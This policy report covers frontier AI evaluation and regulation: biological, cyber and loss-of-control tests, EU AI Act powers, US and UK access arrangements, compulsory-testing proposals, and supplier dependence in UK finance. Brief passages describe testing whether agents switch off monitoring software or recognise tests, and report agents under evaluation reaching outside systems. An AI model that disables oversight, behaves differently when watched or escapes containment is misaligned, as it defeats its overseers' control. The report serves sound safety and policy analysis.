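### What the tests examine

Most of this testing concerns biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control.

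Tests for biological weapons risk measure how much practical help a model gives a novice beyond what a search engine would. Testers can give two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory task, which needs some of the skills used to make such weapons, and let only one group use the model. The other group provides a baseline, because some novices might succeed without the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, lists such baselines, consistent procedures and a proper effort to draw out the model's abilities among the things that make a finding valid.

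Cyber tests are easier to score because the model either reaches a protected file or doesn't. Testers build a copy of a company's network, plant weaknesses in it, and see how far the model gets without help.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the instructions of the people responsible for it and they cannot easily stop it. Testers might give an agent a routine office task and a chance to switch off the software that monitors it. An agent that leaves that software running may be well behaved, or it may have recognised the test.

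In all three fields, testers have to test the model's abilities separately from its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that catch some dangerous answers. A refusal therefore does not show that the model lacks the knowledge, and someone who steals or downloads the model may be able to remove the safeguards. A thorough test uses a version with the safeguards off, which only the developer can supply, to find out what the model could do. It also uses the public version to find out whether a determined user could get round the safeguards.

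According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), an evaluation sets a lower bound on a model's abilities. Completing a task shows that the model has the ability, but failing even a thorough test doesn't show that it lacks it, because a more skilful tester might have got it to succeed.

Testers of the bank's chatbot wanted to know how often an ordinary conversation goes wrong, but here they want to know the best result a patient and hostile user could get. An average over ordinary conversations is almost no use for that. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of network in 1% of attempts. A tester who runs 50 attempts has a 61% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who runs 500 has a 99% chance of getting in at least once. If the attack is automated, the extra 450 attempts may cost the attacker very little money.

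### Why real users are the wrong testers

Suppose one user in a million would seriously try to get help with a weapon. A live trial with 10,000 users has about a 1% chance of including such a person. After release to 100 million users, the model would have about a hundred such users. The trial would almost certainly end without an incident, but that would provide nearly no evidence about how dangerous the model is.

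A trial that did include such a person would be worse. The bank can pause its chatbot after the third serious error and compensate the customers, but no stopping rule can take back instructions that someone has already copied. The people at risk would also be strangers who never agreed to the trial.

The time limit is also a problem because a model's abilities can grow after a trial ends, even if the developer changes nothing, as users connect it to new tools and share better ways to instruct it. A six-month trial would measure what people had learned to do with the model in those six months.

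Once experts have measured a model's abilities in isolation, supervised use is still a good way to test its safeguards. A developer could first release the model to a few hundred vetted security engineers and biologists, under an agreed plan. That would show whether the filters block legitimate work and whether the developer's staff notice suspicious requests, some of which the testers could plant.

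### Containment and the choice of tester

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that AI agents under evaluation reached outside systems in July 2026, so secure containment has to be a condition of such testing. An authority should ask for evidence of containment before the first test, just as a laboratory has to show its containment before it receives a dangerous virus. At a minimum, the test environment should have no route to the public internet and hold no working passwords for real systems. The people monitoring the test should use equipment the agent cannot reach, and someone outside the test team should have the authority to shut it down.

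Containment makes the tests less realistic. An agent that normally searches the web will perform worse in a closed network, so testers may underestimate it. They can build imitation websites and services, although this takes time and money. They should not reconnect the agent to the real internet to get a better score.

The developer's staff know the model best and can begin testing before training is complete, but they work for a company that wants to release it. Independent testers have less reason to hope for a good result, although the developer often pays them and decides what they may see. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), argues for rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies' safety and security practices. Only government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons and of hostile states' methods.

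All of them are short of capacity. Axios describes evaluators struggling with the pace of development and the soaring cost of computing power, while the models' abilities are becoming harder to measure. A legal right to test a model is of little use without people who can test it well, so officials planning such a programme should find out early who would do the work.

### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack. These duties are mandatory for any provider that offers such a model in the EU, but the provider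 does the testing itself or chooses who does it.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet the duties. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories also agree to report to the AI Office on each model and, in many cases, to bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that does not sign still has the duties in Article 55 and must show the AI Office that it complies in another way.

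Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model through the AI Office or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do so when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by deeper technical means, including the source code, and the developer cannot lawfully refuse. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, together with powers to demand documents, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. The fines have the same ceiling as those for breaches of the high-risk duties, and the Commission can restrict access to a model, as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains.

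The Article 92 power is the strongest of its kind now in force, but it works as an investigation and does not require every new model to go to the AI Office before release. There is also some doubt about whether it covers models that a company uses only internally. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that wanted to resist an early evaluation would probably cite that exception first.

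The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Starting with documents is sensible because they can show where a technical test would be most useful. But the evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the expected tens of models cross the computing threshold, the unit will have about one person for each.

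### Access by agreement in Britain and the United States

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, needs developers' agreement to get access. It can offer them expertise and a second opinion before release, but it cannot fine those that refuse.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, works similarly. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models before release for national security risks, including cyber and biological ones, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order adding a second voluntary route. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and deciding which count as "covered frontier models". Developers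 may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance.

In practice, refusal may be harder than the order suggests. Mondaq, a legal publisher, warns that a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation, so taking part may become close to compulsory. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) supports this view, reporting that by mid-July fears about cyber attacks had twice pushed officials into improvised regulation, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Such pressure can get a dangerous model tested quickly, but the company has no published criteria to meet and nowhere to appeal, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat favoured companies more gently.

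The companies' latest promises do not change this situation. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six AI companies signed a White House accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord is voluntary, although the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

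| Arrangement | What it asks of the developer | May the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55, AI Act | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No, if it offers the model in the EU |
| Code of Practice | Meet those duties by agreed methods | Yes, but it must show another way of complying |
| Article 92, AI Act | Give the Commission access for an evaluation | No; refusal can lead to a fine |
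| UK AI Security Institute | Give access under an agreement | Yes |
| CAISI and the June 2026 order | Give access before release | Yes, though refusal may bring scrutiny |

### Three proposals for compulsory testing

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by the brokerage industry that polices brokers under government supervision. Developers would at first voluntarily share their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. This requirement could also cover foreign and openly downloadable models, but less advanced models would be exempt.

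The body would use performance on regularly updated benchmarks to decide which models to cover. This avoids the main fault of the EU's fixed computing threshold, but a developer might be able to keep a model's scores just below the cutoff. Testing could also last at most 30 days, which might be enough for a cyber test but not for a laboratory study with novices. And because the deadline is set by the release date, a company could use a dangerous model internally for months before anyone else examined it.

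ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* raises the question of why companies outside the United States would submit to American approval. Access to the US market is a good reason for those that sell subscriptions there, but a weak one for developers that publish their models for anyone to download.

In July, the administration was considering such a watchdog, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year. Instead, the voluntary accord came in September, and at the end of November another laboratory's chief executive was still asking Congress to make testing compulsory.

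In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control of the industry's overall pace. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, which closes the gap in Hassabis's plan. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would run compulsory tests. The government could block a model's release, or its further training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions.

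Much depends on how much risk counts as unacceptable. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic was much narrower, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyber attack or escape from the developer's control. It is hard to show that a risk is imminent by testing a model's abilities, because testers may find that the model gives real help with a pathogen without knowing who might use that help, or when. A developer could then argue that the danger was serious but not imminent, and release the model.

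Amodei's outline is not a bill, and Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the administration to veto anything they pass.

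The oldest of the three proposals is already a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in September 2025. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up an evaluation programme, and developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, would have to take part. On request, they would hand over code, training data and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to copy it. A developer that did not comply could not deploy the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

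Under the bill, the department would give each developer a formal report on the risks it found, but a developer that had taken part and supplied the material could release the model however bad the report was. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to recommend permanent rules based on what it had learned. Of the three proposals, the bill is the closest to a compulsory sandbox, because it would compel companies to take part in an experiment and leave the decision about licensing for later. Amodei's plan and the second stage of Hassabis's would create a licence.

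This is a strength if nobody yet knows what a pass mark should be, but a serious weakness if the first test reveals a severe danger, because the department would have to rely on other laws or on persuasion. MIRI, a research institute concerned with threats to human survival from AI, welcomes the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) and finds only small problems with it. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action since the bill went to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse with the current Congress, as will the two sandbox bills.

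### Five questions about the design

Shortly after Hassabis published his plan, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy examined the FINRA model in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They name five unresolved questions: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. The three are experts at think tanks, two at the Council on Foreign Relations and one at the Brookings Institution. Two of them previously worked on AI for the National Security Agency and the government's standards institute.

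An examiner funded by the developers it examines may not be independent. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 crisis, when they took fees from the issuers whose securities they rated. Hassabis expects most of the funding to come from industry. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator that wants its contract renewed still has a reason to be lenient. Nguyen and colleagues would let industry fund shared testing tools but not the people who define what "safe" means.

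A body with early access to every laboratory's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and its findings could be dangerous to publish. If intelligence agencies take over to protect the secrets, outsiders can no longer see the work. Without the agencies, though, the testers may miss a capability that a hostile state finds first. One proposal is to agree on three levels of disclosure before testing begins: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details.

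Other governments may not accept the verdict of an American body funded by American companies, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. The proposal calls for reserved board seats for allied governments and public interest groups. These would make the body more legitimate, but each extra seat makes it harder to share classified results with the board.

Access is the most pressing of the five for anyone deciding whether to compel participation. In the United States, according to Nguyen and colleagues, developers grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. An examiner who criticises one model may therefore wait longer to see the next. Nguyen and colleagues propose multi-year agreements that combine access and funding and cover unreleased models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its access or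 its money. Finding skilled staff is a separate problem, because most people who can do this work have jobs in the industry.

Measurement may be the hardest problem, since there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Benchmarks quickly become too easy, results are often reported without their uncertainty, and the model changes after the test. The proposal is to certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring, and to describe early results as provisional. Calling the results provisional is honest, but it makes it harder to justify a rule that a model must pass before release. A company that loses months of sales will challenge a test that its own designers call provisional, and it may well win. It would be safer to make participation compulsory first and add the power to block releases once testers can defend their methods in court.

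The details of testing are easily left until last. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules specified how state laws would be replaced in far more detail than it specified measurement methods, thresholds or the bodies that would carry out assessments.

### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

Two of the three proposals come from heads of companies that the rules would cover. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), a conservative commentary, asks who would benefit most from the rules Amodei wants. If compulsory testing cost each developer $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on the tests, and a rival with $100 million would spend 20%.

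The proposals partly address this objection. Hassabis would exempt all models behind the frontier. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's June framework would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers that earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on research and development. The rival in the example would pay nothing until it had grown considerably.

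The objection is stronger when it concerns influence over the tests. Hassabis's body would at first develop them in consultation with the leading laboratories, whose engineers would know what to expect and could suggest tests that suit their own models. Newcomers would see the tests only once they were finished. Hidden test cases would help, and Hassabis wants the body to write its own eventually. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that governments and civil society join the companies in writing the standards, which would also limit the leading laboratories' advantage.

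The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which no AI company wrote, could be the hardest on small firms. It sets no minimum revenue and defines a developer to include anyone who owns or "substantially modifies" a covered model. A ten-person company that adapts a large, freely downloadable model for hospitals might have to join the programme, answer demands for data it never had, and pay $1 million a day if it failed to comply. A revenue threshold would exempt that company, but it would also exempt a small company that found an inexpensive way to train a dangerous model.

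## The case for and against requiring suppliers to take part

Requiring suppliers to take part is worth considering only if the organisations that use AI depend on companies they cannot examine. The best British evidence on this is the Bank of England and FCA's survey of financial firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published on 26 October 2026.

### How much financial firms depend on suppliers

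The authorities received responses from 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies, and 105 of these completed the full questionnaire, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Firms decided for themselves which of their AI systems were "high materiality", meaning especially important to the business. Wraight gives the main results beside those of 2024:

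| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party share of all reported AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |
| High-materiality share of all reported AI systems | 16% | 7% |

The figure in the last row fell because firms added minor systems faster than important ones. The number of important systems still rose, so the number that came from outside companies must have risen by more than half. Some of that increase may come from a change in who answered, and the authorities warn against comparing the surveys directly. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all systems, while almost half of the respondents had ten or fewer. The shares therefore describe the heaviest users much better than they describe a typical firm.

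Firms understand the AI systems they buy far less well than those they build. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, against 77% for systems they had developed themselves, and 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. These figures are self-reported, and a bank may well overrate its grasp of a system its staff built, but overconfidence is unlikely to explain a gap of 53 percentage points. More than half (54%) also had trouble applying their usual checks for model errors to vendors' models.

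In the most recent figures, the three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to DIGIT. In 2024 the top three suppliers' shares were 73% for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data, according to the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). These percentages count relationships, so a bank's contract for its payment system counts the same as its contract for a tool that summarises meetings. Based on these figures, a duty aimed at the biggest cloud companies would probably reach most of the computing but could miss many model developers.

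### What the interested parties have asked for

Much of the recent argument about suppliers took place in a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The FSB (2026) asked for comments by 22 July on draft practices for financial firms that use AI.

The Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers (2026), two associations of banks that operate in the United States, asked regulators to standardise what AI suppliers disclose and to use their existing powers over suppliers. They also wanted regulators to accept that a bank cannot examine every company in a long supply chain. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wanted authorities to monitor how many firms rely on the same models and suppliers, and to run sector-wide exercises.

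The British technology trade association techUK prefers more competition and a wider choice of suppliers, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026). But in its *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption*, about the 2024 survey, techUK also saw a "need for stronger oversight of external AI providers", which could mean oversight by customers or by the state.

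None of these proposals would compel a supplier to enter a sandbox, so the case for doing so has to be built from complaints that people made in support of other remedies. Its four parts concern information, shared benefits, selection and bargaining power, and each needs a reason why something milder would not be enough.

### What the deployer cannot see

A bank whose chatbot misstates a fee may need the supplier's engineers to find the cause, and requiring suppliers to take part would make those engineers available. The bank associations report that training data is often proprietary and inaccessible, and that risks can start with a supplier's own suppliers, where a bank can't see them.

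Suppliers could provide much of the missing information in a document, though. The associations suggest "nutritional labels", standard summaries of a model's data, or a bill of materials that lists its components. They also point to a Colorado law, effective 1 January 2027, that will require developers of certain automated decision systems to tell deployers what categories of data they trained the system on, its known limitations, and when they materially change it. Such a duty costs much less than a trial and helps every customer, including those that would never apply to a sandbox.

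A supplier can only disclose what it knows, such as that its model is unreliable at arithmetic. It cannot tell a regulator how quickly six banks would notice a faulty update, because nobody has tested this. The lack of information justifies requiring suppliers to disclose what they know for most purposes, and requiring them to take part in tests only where nobody yet has the answer.

The banks do not ask for complete transparency. Their associations think that effective oversight of large language models may depend more on outcomes, monitoring and controls on each use than on seeing how the models work inside. They are right about ordinary errors, because an employee who checks 3,000 answers can learn the error rate without knowing anything about the training data.

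Suppliers can object that taking part would expose their trade secrets and make their products less secure, and the security risk is the more serious one for the public. But the most useful tests need less access than these objections imply. For the faulty update, the supplier has to deliver an altered version of its model, but it does not have to hand over the model's weights or explain how it trained them. For other tests, the supplier could run the authority's questions on its own computers while an official watches. The official would then need to confirm that the version being tested was the one customers use. That is a technical problem, but a much smaller one than storing the model safely in a government building.

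### Who pays for a test and who gains

Suppose ten deployers use the same model. A thorough test would cost the supplier £400,000, because it would have to prepare a special version and lend several engineers. The supplier would gain £150,000 through fewer complaints and repairs. Each deployer would gain £100,000, because it would avoid some errors and could do less testing of its own. The total benefit would be £1.15 million, which is £750,000 more than the cost. But the supplier would lose £250,000, so it refuses.

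The deployers could easily make up the shortfall. If each paid £25,000, each would still be £75,000 better off. But there are good reasons to expect that they won't pay.

Deployers may not know who the supplier's other customers are. Each also has a reason to wait for others to pay. Two deployers cannot fund the £250,000 test, since neither would pay more than the £100,000 it stands to gain, but three can fund it for about £83,000 each, and the other seven would benefit without paying. Some deployers compete with one another and may dislike paying for a rival's improvement. And a supplier that discovers its customers would together pay up to £1 million has no reason to accept only £250,000.

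The deployers could fund the test if one of them had much more to gain than the rest. A bank that expected to gain £300,000 would pay the whole shortfall itself. A trade association could also collect pledges of £25,000 and return the money unless all ten deployers signed. A bank that refused would then save £25,000 but lose a test worth £100,000 to it. This works only if everyone believes the association would cancel the test even after nine had signed. Showing the results only to those who paid would also solve the funding problem, but it would leave the other deployers' customers exposed to a known fault.

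The authority could also pay the £250,000 itself. Somebody must organise the payment because the benefits are shared, but that alone does not show that anyone must be compelled.

Paying suppliers to take part has another advantage over compelling them, because whoever pays has to ask whether the test is worth the money. If only two deployers used the model, the test would bring £350,000 in benefits, £50,000 less than it costs. An authority that can spend the supplier's money might order it anyway. On these figures, a test is worthwhile only if at least three deployers use the model, and duplication can wipe out the gain even when ten do. If three national authorities each demanded their own version of the same test, the supplier's costs would rise to £1.2 million, which would exceed the total benefit unless the second and third tests revealed something new.

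These are reasons to limit any duty to widely used models and to accept another authority's results, but they do not rule a duty out. A supplier with ten customers could recover its £250,000 by charging each one £25,000 more, and the deployers would then pay the same as they would have under a voluntary agreement.

The example counts only the benefits to the supplier and the deployers. Better Markets argues that firms have little private incentive to manage risks that mostly harm others. Suppose each deployer would gain £10,000 from a test, while their customers and the wider market would avoid £2 million of losses. The companies' combined benefit would be £250,000, so they would not agree to fund a £400,000 test, even though its benefit to the public would far exceed its cost.

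Better Markets illustrates the danger with the October 2025 crash in cryptocurrency prices, when automated programs sold at the same time. The crash forced about $19.3 billion of sales and wiped out some 1.6 million accounts within an hour. It is a good example of losses that no single firm had a reason to prevent. It is weaker evidence for requiring AI suppliers to take part, because Better Markets does not trace the selling to a common model or supplier.

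### Which suppliers would stay away

If the authority pays suppliers to take part, it will tend to attract the ones that least need testing. Suppose the supplier in the example would lose £3 million in sales if a finding of a serious fault were published. Before it agrees to a test, it will want compensation for that risk as well as for its £250,000 shortfall.

| Supplier's private estimate of the chance that the test finds a serious fault | Expected loss of sales | Payment it needs in order to agree |
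|---|---|---|
| 1% | £30,000 | £280,000 |
| 10% | £300,000 | £550,000 |
| 50% | £1.5 million | £1.75 million |

The ten deployers gain £1 million between them, which is enough to pay a supplier that is confident or slightly worried, but not one that expects to fail. An authority with a larger budget could pay that supplier too, but it would be giving the most money to the supplier with the worst product. Selection is the best of the four arguments for compulsion because neither money nor good organisation solves the problem.

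Customers might be able to discourage suppliers from refusing tests by treating a refusal as a warning. A supplier with a fairly good product would then agree to a test to avoid being grouped with the worst, and the next-best supplier would face the same pressure. In practice, a refusal is hard to interpret. For example, three of ten suppliers might have a serious fault and refuse the test, while four of the seven sound ones refuse because it is expensive. A customer who avoids all seven refusers would avoid four sound suppliers. The regulator would test the three volunteers and find no serious faults, although 30% of suppliers have one.

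The regulator could correct this without testing every supplier. If it chose three of the ten at random and could compel them to take part, it would have a 71% chance of including at least one faulty product. With five, the chance would be 92%. Random selection costs the industry much less than requiring every supplier to take part, and it gives a fairer picture than relying on volunteers. It doesn't help where three companies dominate the market, because the regulator then needs to know about those three.

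There is little direct evidence that weak suppliers stay away, because nobody has tested the products of the companies that refused. A supplier can also volunteer for reasons unrelated to quality. When Anthropic gave firms in the FCA's sandbox access to its models, it also put those models in front of possible customers. The argument is sound in theory, but an official should not quote a figure for how much selection distorts the results.

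The main risk of requiring suppliers to take part is that they could become less candid. A supplier that joins to get help has a reason to mention a problem that puzzles its engineers. If the law makes it join, its lawyers will probably review each answer, and its engineers will answer only the questions they are asked. Regulators might therefore learn more from five willing suppliers than from ten that were forced to join.

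How much the supplier's goodwill matters depends on the test. If the authority wants to hear about near misses and half-understood faults, it needs that goodwill, and compulsion will probably make the answers worse. If it wants to measure how long six banks take to detect a planted error, the supplier's attitude has much less effect on the result. An uncooperative supplier could still plant an error that is too easy to find, so the authority should choose the type of fault itself. Compulsion therefore suits the systemic tests better than the open-ended conversations that make an ordinary sandbox useful. An authority that wants both should keep a voluntary programme for those conversations, run by different staff from the compulsory tests.

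Participation can also look like official approval. A supplier might advertise that it had "completed testing with the regulator" when the test covered only one use of an old version. Requiring participation partly solves this, because taking part doesn't set a supplier apart if its main competitors all had to do it too. The public may still assume that a regulator would have stopped anything dangerous. Better Markets similarly fears that voluntary practices could become "a document that validates whatever an institution was already doing". A compulsory test with no pass mark could have the same effect unless the authority states publicly what it did not examine.

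### One customer against a large supplier

The bank associations argue that banks rely on a small group of powerful AI vendors, which inherently limits any one bank's ability to negotiate safeguards, transparency and control. A bank that pays £2 million a year to a supplier with £10 billion of annual revenue accounts for 0.02% of that revenue. If the bank left, the supplier would lose very little, but the bank might have to spend £5 million rebuilding its software around another model.

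A bank's threat to switch suppliers is also not very believable. A replacement model has different errors and biases, so the bank would have to repeat much of its testing. The associations say that in some cases a bank could not replace its supplier without seriously harming essential services, and they ask regulators not to treat a plan to switch as the only acceptable protection.

Banks could negotiate together, but ten customers of that size would still provide only 0.2% of the supplier's revenue. If a regulator had the legal power to make suppliers take part in tests as a condition of selling to the country's financial firms, the supplier would have to weigh the cost of the tests against its sales to all those firms.

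techUK's answer is to put customers in a stronger position. Wraight reports that techUK's November report argues British finance can stay in control without owning the technology, provided that firms have capability, control and choice. More competition would also help with some of the other problems, because a fault in one supplier's model does less damage if fewer banks use it. But competition takes years to develop, and suppliers compete on what their customers notice. Most customers notice price, speed and the quality of the answers before whether a regulator could test the model.

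Regulators can help firms depend less on vendors without compelling anyone to take part. *How FCA could help tackle third-party risk in AI*, an article in the financial trade publication Risk.net, describes the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox as a way to improve explainability and reduce reliance on vendors. A small firm can compare models there before signing a contract, when its bargaining power is greatest. Once the trial ends, however, it has to pay for its own computers, and many firms will go back to renting the largest models because they perform better.

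The regulator's bargaining power is also limited. A supplier that earns £200,000 a year from a small country would rather leave than accept a test with a net cost of £250,000. Its customers there would lose a product they had chosen and might switch to a worse one. A small country then has about as little bargaining power with a large supplier as a single bank does.

The threat to leave is more believable from some suppliers than from others. A large developer is unlikely to abandon London's banks over a £400,000 test, but a specialist that sells fraud detection to four British lenders might. Small countries can reduce the risk of losing suppliers by joining a larger country's test or accepting its results. If a supplier still threatens to leave, the authority should ask how the supplier's deployers would manage without the product. A supplier that no one can do without has a strong bargaining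 position, but its failure would also do the most harm.

### Who is responsible after a compulsory test

A bank may check a supplier's model less carefully if the regulator has already tested it. If the model failed, the bank's managers could say they had relied on an official test, which is a much better excuse than having relied on the supplier's own claims. Many firms would probably rely on someone else's work, since 81% already depend on vendor assurance and contracts.

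The two American submissions to the FSB disagree about whether financial firms should share responsibility for AI with their suppliers. Better Markets wants a named senior person at the financial firm to answer for the outcomes of every material or high-risk use, and would not let that responsibility pass to a vendor, even when nobody can explain a particular decision. The bank associations agree that financial firms remain accountable for how they deploy AI, but want developers, cloud companies and deployers to share responsibility according to what each can find out and influence.

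The two views are easier to reconcile if one separates what a bank owes its customer from what the bank and its supplier owe each other. If the chatbot misstates a fee, the bank should compensate the customer, who chose the bank and has never heard of the supplier. The bank should then be able to recover the money if the supplier caused the error, for example by changing the model without notice, but not if the bank caused it, for example by loading an old price list. A compulsory test would help settle such disputes by recording which version worked and under what conditions.

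This would not entirely prevent complacency. A bank might still take a favourable test as permission to spend less on monitoring. In the cost example, part of each deployer's £100,000 gain came from doing less testing of its own. That saving is real if the bank cuts only tests that would have repeated the supplier's work, but it is a false economy if the bank stops checking its own documents, filters and staff, which no test of the supplier's model can cover.

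### Unequal burdens on banks and other firms

The bank associations object to rules that apply only to banks. They argue that strict expectations would discourage banks from adopting AI and push business towards less regulated competitors. They also argue that systemic risk from AI is just as likely to arise outside banking, so any intervention to address it should cover critical infrastructure generally. Banks have an interest in seeing their competitors regulated. But Better Markets, which usually wants stricter rules for banks, also thinks that much of the fastest and least supervised use of AI agents is at non-bank lenders, insurance start-ups and automated investment advisers.

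A duty on suppliers is fairer in this respect than a duty on banks, because one test of a shared model can benefit the bank, the online lender and the insurer that all use it. But the fairness depends on what triggers the duty. If it applies only to suppliers that sell to banks, a supplier may recover the whole cost from its bank customers. In the example, each of ten banks would pay £25,000 more, while an online lender that rented the same model would pay nothing extra and could still read the published lessons. A large bank would hardly notice the increase, but a small one might decide it could not afford the better model. Better Markets already worries that AI favours the largest institutions, whose data and computing power community banks cannot match.

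The duty to take part could instead depend on the model's importance across the economy, whoever its customers are. The supplier could then spread the cost across all its customers, and a hospital would learn about a fault that a bank had found. A financial regulator would struggle to run such a scheme alone, because it has no authority over the hospital and may know nothing about how a wrong answer harms a patient.

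## Existing powers to make suppliers take part in tests

Some suppliers already have to undergo tests or inspections. Britain, the EU and the United States all have laws that cover the companies banks depend on as well as the banks themselves. Legislators wrote these laws mainly with data centres and payment software in mind, so most of the tests check whether a service keeps running rather than whether its answers are right.

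| Power | Suppliers it covers | Compulsory tests | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK critical third parties regime | Nine companies that the Treasury has designated | Scenario tests every year, and exercises with client firms every two years | Public censure, or limits on selling to financial firms, but no fine |
| EU oversight of critical suppliers | 19 companies on the November 2025 list | None, but an EU authority can demand information and inspect | Daily penalties for withholding information or obstructing an inspection |
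| EU attack simulations | Technology suppliers to the important functions of larger financial firms | A simulated attack on the firm's live systems, usually every three years | Breach of contract, and trouble for the firm with its own supervisor |
| US Bank Service Company Act | Companies that perform certain services for banks | None, but regulators can examine the service | Mostly pressure through the bank |

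### How nine companies came under British oversight

Parliament created the critical third parties regime in 2023 by adding sections 312L to 312W to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. Three regulators run it together: the Bank of England, the FCA, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. They published the final rules in November 2024. The regime came into force on 1 January 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*.

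The UK's rules for critical third parties applied to no firm for eighteen months. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services in Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world, including those of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland. Amazon traced the fault to the software that automatically updates the internet addresses of one of its databases. The Treasury Committee asked ministers why they had not designated Amazon under the rules. MLex's *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year with no firms* reported that, as the regime's first anniversary approached, still no firm had been designated.

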